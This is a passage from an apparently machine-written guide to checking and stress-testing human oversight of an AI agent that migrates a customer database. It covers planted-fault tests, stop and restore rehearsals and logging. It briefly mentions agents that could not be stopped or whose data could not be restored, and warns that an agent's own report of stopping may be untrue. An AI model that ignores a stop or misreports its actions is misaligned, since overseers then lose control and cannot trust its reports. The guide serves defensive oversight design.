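Moving a shop's customer records isn't a listed high-risk use, so Article 14 wouldn't require any of the migration's checks. Langer and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight are still useful. The person overseeing the system needs enough power over it, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. An engineer who earns a bonus for finishing the migration this week may have the power and the facts but still be the wrong person to approve step 7.

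### Roles for the eight steps

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) recommends deciding for each unit of work whether AI takes part, what must happen before anyone accepts its output, and what to do if the output fails. A program should decide whether to accept the output if it can test the requirement. Otherwise, an authorised person should decide. Tan applied this method to the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-generated design passed all 23 automatic checks, but some of the favourable stress results lacked the required evidence that the calculation was accurate enough, so they went to an engineer. Tan tested the method on only this one case, which shows that it is practical but not that it makes work safer.

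The table applies the same questions to the migration.

| Step | Who acts | Who checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the target | The agent and the database's owner, separately | A program compares their answers and the number of customers | The owner clarifies the request |
| 2. Back up | The agent | A program checks the backup's age and completeness | The agent makes a new backup |
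| 3. Test the restore | The agent, on a separate machine | A program compares the restored records with the original counts | The agent returns to step 2 |
| 4. Write the script | The agent | A second agent, with another company's model, writes tests without seeing the script | An engineer reads the script and the tests |
| 5. Run on a copy | The agent | A program runs the tests | The agent returns to step 4 |
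| 6. Run on production | The agent starts the tested script | An engineer approves the run, and the script checks the target and the results | The script stops and the engineer decides whether to reverse it |
| 7. Delete the old copy | A fixed script, after two people approve | The two people work separately, and the script repeats its checks | The old tables stay |
| 8. Revoke the credential | The agent | A separate program tries to log in | The administrator revokes it |

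Working independently and comparing answers takes little effort in step 1 but would waste effort in steps 2, 3 and 5, where a program can test the result. The second agent belongs in step 4 because the script has no effect until someone runs it, and the trial on a copy may reveal an error that both agents share.

In step 7, after the two people have recorded their findings, an agent could also compare their notes with the list of applications that use the database and point out any they haven't checked, such as the tax report. Its comments could give them a reason to wait but should never count as an approval.

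## Test whether the checks catch errors

Every step of the migration now has a checker, but the log shows only that someone recorded each check, not whether the check worked. At the Sydney children's hospital, nurses double-checked 93.5% of the doses that required an independent double check, but almost none of those checks were independent.

### Why people skip required checks

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* draws on 14 studies. Barriers to double-checking included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the drug carried little risk. Some junior nurses hesitated to ask senior colleagues for fear of annoying them. On British children's wards, nurses completed 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90% of the time, but independently double-checked dose calculations only 30% of the time.

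Four of the studies tested remedies.

| Remedy | How researchers measured adherence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers for the second nurse's signature, with training and posters (insulin, United States) | Audit of patients' charts | 35% | 72% |
| Reminders, weekly feedback and a check built into the pause before each procedure (infusion pumps, United States) | Data collection forms | 0% | 90% |
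| Retraining and a new written procedure (dose calculations, Malaysia) | Covert observation | 79% | 5% |
| A compulsory check with barcode tracking and audits (high-risk drugs, China) | Inspections and nursing records | Not given | 100% |

In Malaysia, nurses almost stopped doing the check after the retraining. The researchers blamed this on nurses struggling to find a free colleague and being reluctant to interrupt a busy one, and a new written procedure solves neither problem. This was the only one of the four studies in which observers watched nurses covertly. The stickers may have produced more signatures without more checking. The infusion-pump result is more convincing because the checks caught four programming errors before the drugs reached patients. None of the four studies was a randomised trial, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the results.

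People may check very little even when they know they are being watched. Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, had 86 pairs of hospital staff in Lausanne prepare a dose of morphine for a mannequin. The staff's department required an independent double check for opioids, which the researchers scored on seven items: patient, drug, dose, route, time, use of the original prescription and drug, and speaking aloud. The median pair performed one of the seven. Almost half checked the dose, but only 24% checked the patient's identity and 9% the route, and on a ward any of these pairs could still have signed the form for the double check.

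The pairs worked together from the start, so the simulation couldn't show how well a separate checker would have done.

### Planting errors

Hannou and colleagues also hid eight problems in the simulation, including a wristband with a slightly different name and an expired bottle. They based the problems on incidents staff had reported over the previous year. Preparing the scenario took about 15 hours.

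A company can test its own checkpoints in the same way. It uses the hazard table and its record of near misses to pick the faults that each check is supposed to catch. Someone outside the reviewing team then puts one fault at a time into a copy of the workflow. The copy needs its own credential with no access to production, because a reviewer who misses the fault will approve the dangerous action.

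Some of the test cases must contain no fault, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. For each case, the company records three results:

- **Detection:** whether the reviewer stopped the work and named the planted fault. Stopping it for an unrelated reason doesn't count.
- **False rejection:** whether the reviewer stopped sound work.
- **Decision time:** how long the reviewer took. If the comparison query runs for ten minutes and the approval arrives after two, the reviewer didn't wait for the result.

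Requests that arrive all day need a different kind of test, because the reviewer's attention depends on the real queue. The software can add a false request to the queue, block the action if the reviewer approves it, and immediately notify the reviewer that it was a test.

### False threats in airport luggage

Airports have used this method, called threat image projection, for years. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the machine shows that the item was fake, and the screener examines the bag again without it. The projections are meant to let screeners see threats more often, give them feedback and measure their performance.

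There is better evidence that threat image projection measures screeners' performance than that it improves it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A projection score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

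Screeners also caught more of the projected items over the years. They may have become better at finding threats or learned to recognise the stored images, but the data don't show which. The study had no comparison group without projections, so it doesn't show that planting false threats makes screeners better at catching real ones.

### Objections to planted errors

Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower share than on projected images.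 A company should therefore treat its own results as optimistic, especially if planted faults are common in the test, because people miss more faults when faults are rare.

People may also learn to recognise the test. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has local staff run covert tests at airports. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that screeners did worse when a contractor TSA hired in 2015 repeated the tests at 40 airports. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. One small airport struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. In a company, the engineer who plants a fault shouldn't be someone the reviewers talk to every day, and nobody should use the same fault twice with the same reviewer.

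The objection about trust is harder to answer, because reviewers who feel that the company is trying to trick them may become resentful or start to treat strange requests as tests. The company should tell them that it plants faults, though not when, and ask them to treat every fault as real until the software says otherwise. It should also avoid judging individuals on a few results. With 30 results from ten engineers, for example, it can judge only the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener were enough for rough comparisons between groups. Scores that affect someone's job need higher reliability, which took 214 projections on average.

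### How many trials are enough

Suppose reviewers catch all 30 planted faults of one type. If they really missed a share p of such faults, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With no misses in 30 trials, p is 9.5%. A single miss raises this limit to about 15%. For a limit of 1%, the company needs about 300 trials without a miss. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the limit at 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and warns that a study may have recorded no harm because the researchers looked for it carelessly.

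The trials have to be independent. Thirty trials with one engineer mostly measure that engineer's performance, and someone who has found a fault once will look for it again. Repeating an identical test 300 times on a program that always behaves the same way adds almost no information, so the company should vary the conditions instead.

The limit also applies separately to each type of fault. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three to subgroups of patients in the same way. Thirty trials spread evenly over six fault types give only five trials per type, and five trials without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of 45%.

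A combined score for all fault types can hide poor performance on one of them. In the morphine simulation, the pairs caught or avoided 73% of the planted problems overall. While 99% of pairs checked when the patient had last received the drug, only 55% noticed the patient's documented allergy. The combined score also depends on the mix of faults. If reviewers catch all 80 easy faults and 10 of 20 hard ones, they score 90%. If the test includes another 100 easy faults and they catch all of those too, their score rises to 95%, although they still miss half of the hard ones.

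### Rehearsing the stop and the restore

Catching an error helps little if nobody can stop the agent, as happened to Summer Yue, or restore the data, as happened to PocketOS. A company can find such weaknesses by rehearsing on a copy that receives simulated orders.

In the rehearsal, a colleague announces without warning, while the agent is running the migration script, that the script is damaging records. The engineer on duty uses the stop control outside the conversation, and the colleague measures the time until the last change reaches the database. The agent's report that it has stopped doesn't count. For example, if the script changes 1,000 records a second and the stop takes 40 seconds, it alters another 40,000 records.

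Closing the agent may not stop the damage. A command the database has already accepted can keep running after the agent's process ends, and an open connection may keep working after an administrator revokes the credential. The engineer therefore also has to end the database session, then look for scheduled jobs or other agents that could restart the script.

Next, someone who didn't make the backup restores it on a separate machine, following only the written instructions and without the agent's help. Step 3 of the migration has already shown that the file is readable, so this rehearsal tests whether a person can find it, has permission to open it and can finish the restore in the time the company allows. The team records how long the restore took and which orders were missing afterwards. It then tests the script that carries newer orders back to the old tables.

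The company should hold at least one rehearsal without the usual expert. If only one administrator knows the password for the backup, the company will find out without harming its customers.

### What to log and when to redesign

The log should let the company connect a missed error with the conditions in which the reviewer missed it. For each checkpoint, it should contain:

- the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and the permissions of the credential
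- what the reviewer saw, and their answers before and after seeing the agent's evidence
- the decision time and the number of requests waiting
- the type of any planted fault, and whether the reviewer caught it
- sound work that the reviewer stopped, and errors that surfaced later

Someone also has to notice when the testing stops. GAO found that TSA had switched off threat projection for long periods on some new X-ray machines because the software was incompatible. In 2013, almost 14% of airports reported no projection results. The company's software should raise an alarm if a checkpoint has had no planted fault for, say, a month.

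Four kinds of change should make the company reconsider the design, even if nothing has gone wrong.

| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new model | Measure each step's failure rate again and repeat the planted faults, because the new model may make different mistakes and explain them more persuasively. |
| A new tool or a wider credential | Put the four hazard questions to every action it allows, then add planted faults for the new hazards. |
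| More requests per reviewer than in the last test | Reduce the requests or add reviewers, then test at the new load. |
| A fault type that reviewers miss | Change what they see or let a program make the check. Retraining alone is a weak remedy. |

A single missed fault doesn't prove that a check has become worse. A reviewer who misses 10% of faults has a 96% chance of missing at least one in a set of 30. The company should still ask why the reviewer missed it, because the cause could affect other reviewers too. For example, a faulty comparison query will mislead everyone who relies on it.

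### A test plan for the migration

Suppose a software vendor performs the migration for many clients and wants to test the checks before steps 6 and 7. All the figures below are illustrative.

Programs run most of the checks before step 6. To test them, the vendor connects the script to a second copy with plausible records but the wrong identifier, replaces the backup with one that is three days old, and interrupts the script halfway. The script should not start in the first two cases and should recover safely in the third. A few variations of each test are enough. For step 8, the vendor makes the revocation command report success without taking effect, and checks that the login test detects the failure.

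To test step 7, which depends on people, ten engineers each review 15 migrations on copies, working alone. Nine of the migrations contain a planted fault, three of each type, and the other six are sound.

| Case | Result | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid orders missing from the new tables | 29 of 30 caught | 12 minutes |
| Orders attached to the wrong customers | 14 of 30 caught | 21 minutes |
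| An application still reading the old tables | 27 of 30 caught | 15 minutes |
| All planted faults | 70 of 90 caught | 16 minutes |
| Sound migrations | 3 of 60 wrongly stopped | 18 minutes |

The engineers caught 78% of the errors overall, above the 70% that the earlier calculations assumed for one reviewer, but only 47% of the orders attached to the wrong customers. With 30 trials, the true rate for these orders could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64%, which is still below 70%. The engineers spent longest on these cases, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The comparison query only counts records, and the count is the same in both sets of tables, so the query doesn't reveal these errors.

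The vendor should therefore add a query that compares each order's customer in the old and new tables, and block the deletion if any differ. Asking the engineers to look harder would leave them with the same uninformative counts. After the change, the vendor repeats the test with new faults of the same type, because the engineers now know about the old ones.

The 150 reviews take up to 75 hours and cost up to $7,500 at the earlier rate of $50 per half hour. For a vendor with 500 migrations a year, that is up to $15 per migration. A company that moves one database could skip the sound cases and run five trials of each fault type for $750. If a check misses half of the faults, five trials will include at least one miss 97% of the time. If it misses 10%, five trials will include no misses 59% of the time. A small test can therefore expose a useless check, but passing it doesn't show that a check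 is good.
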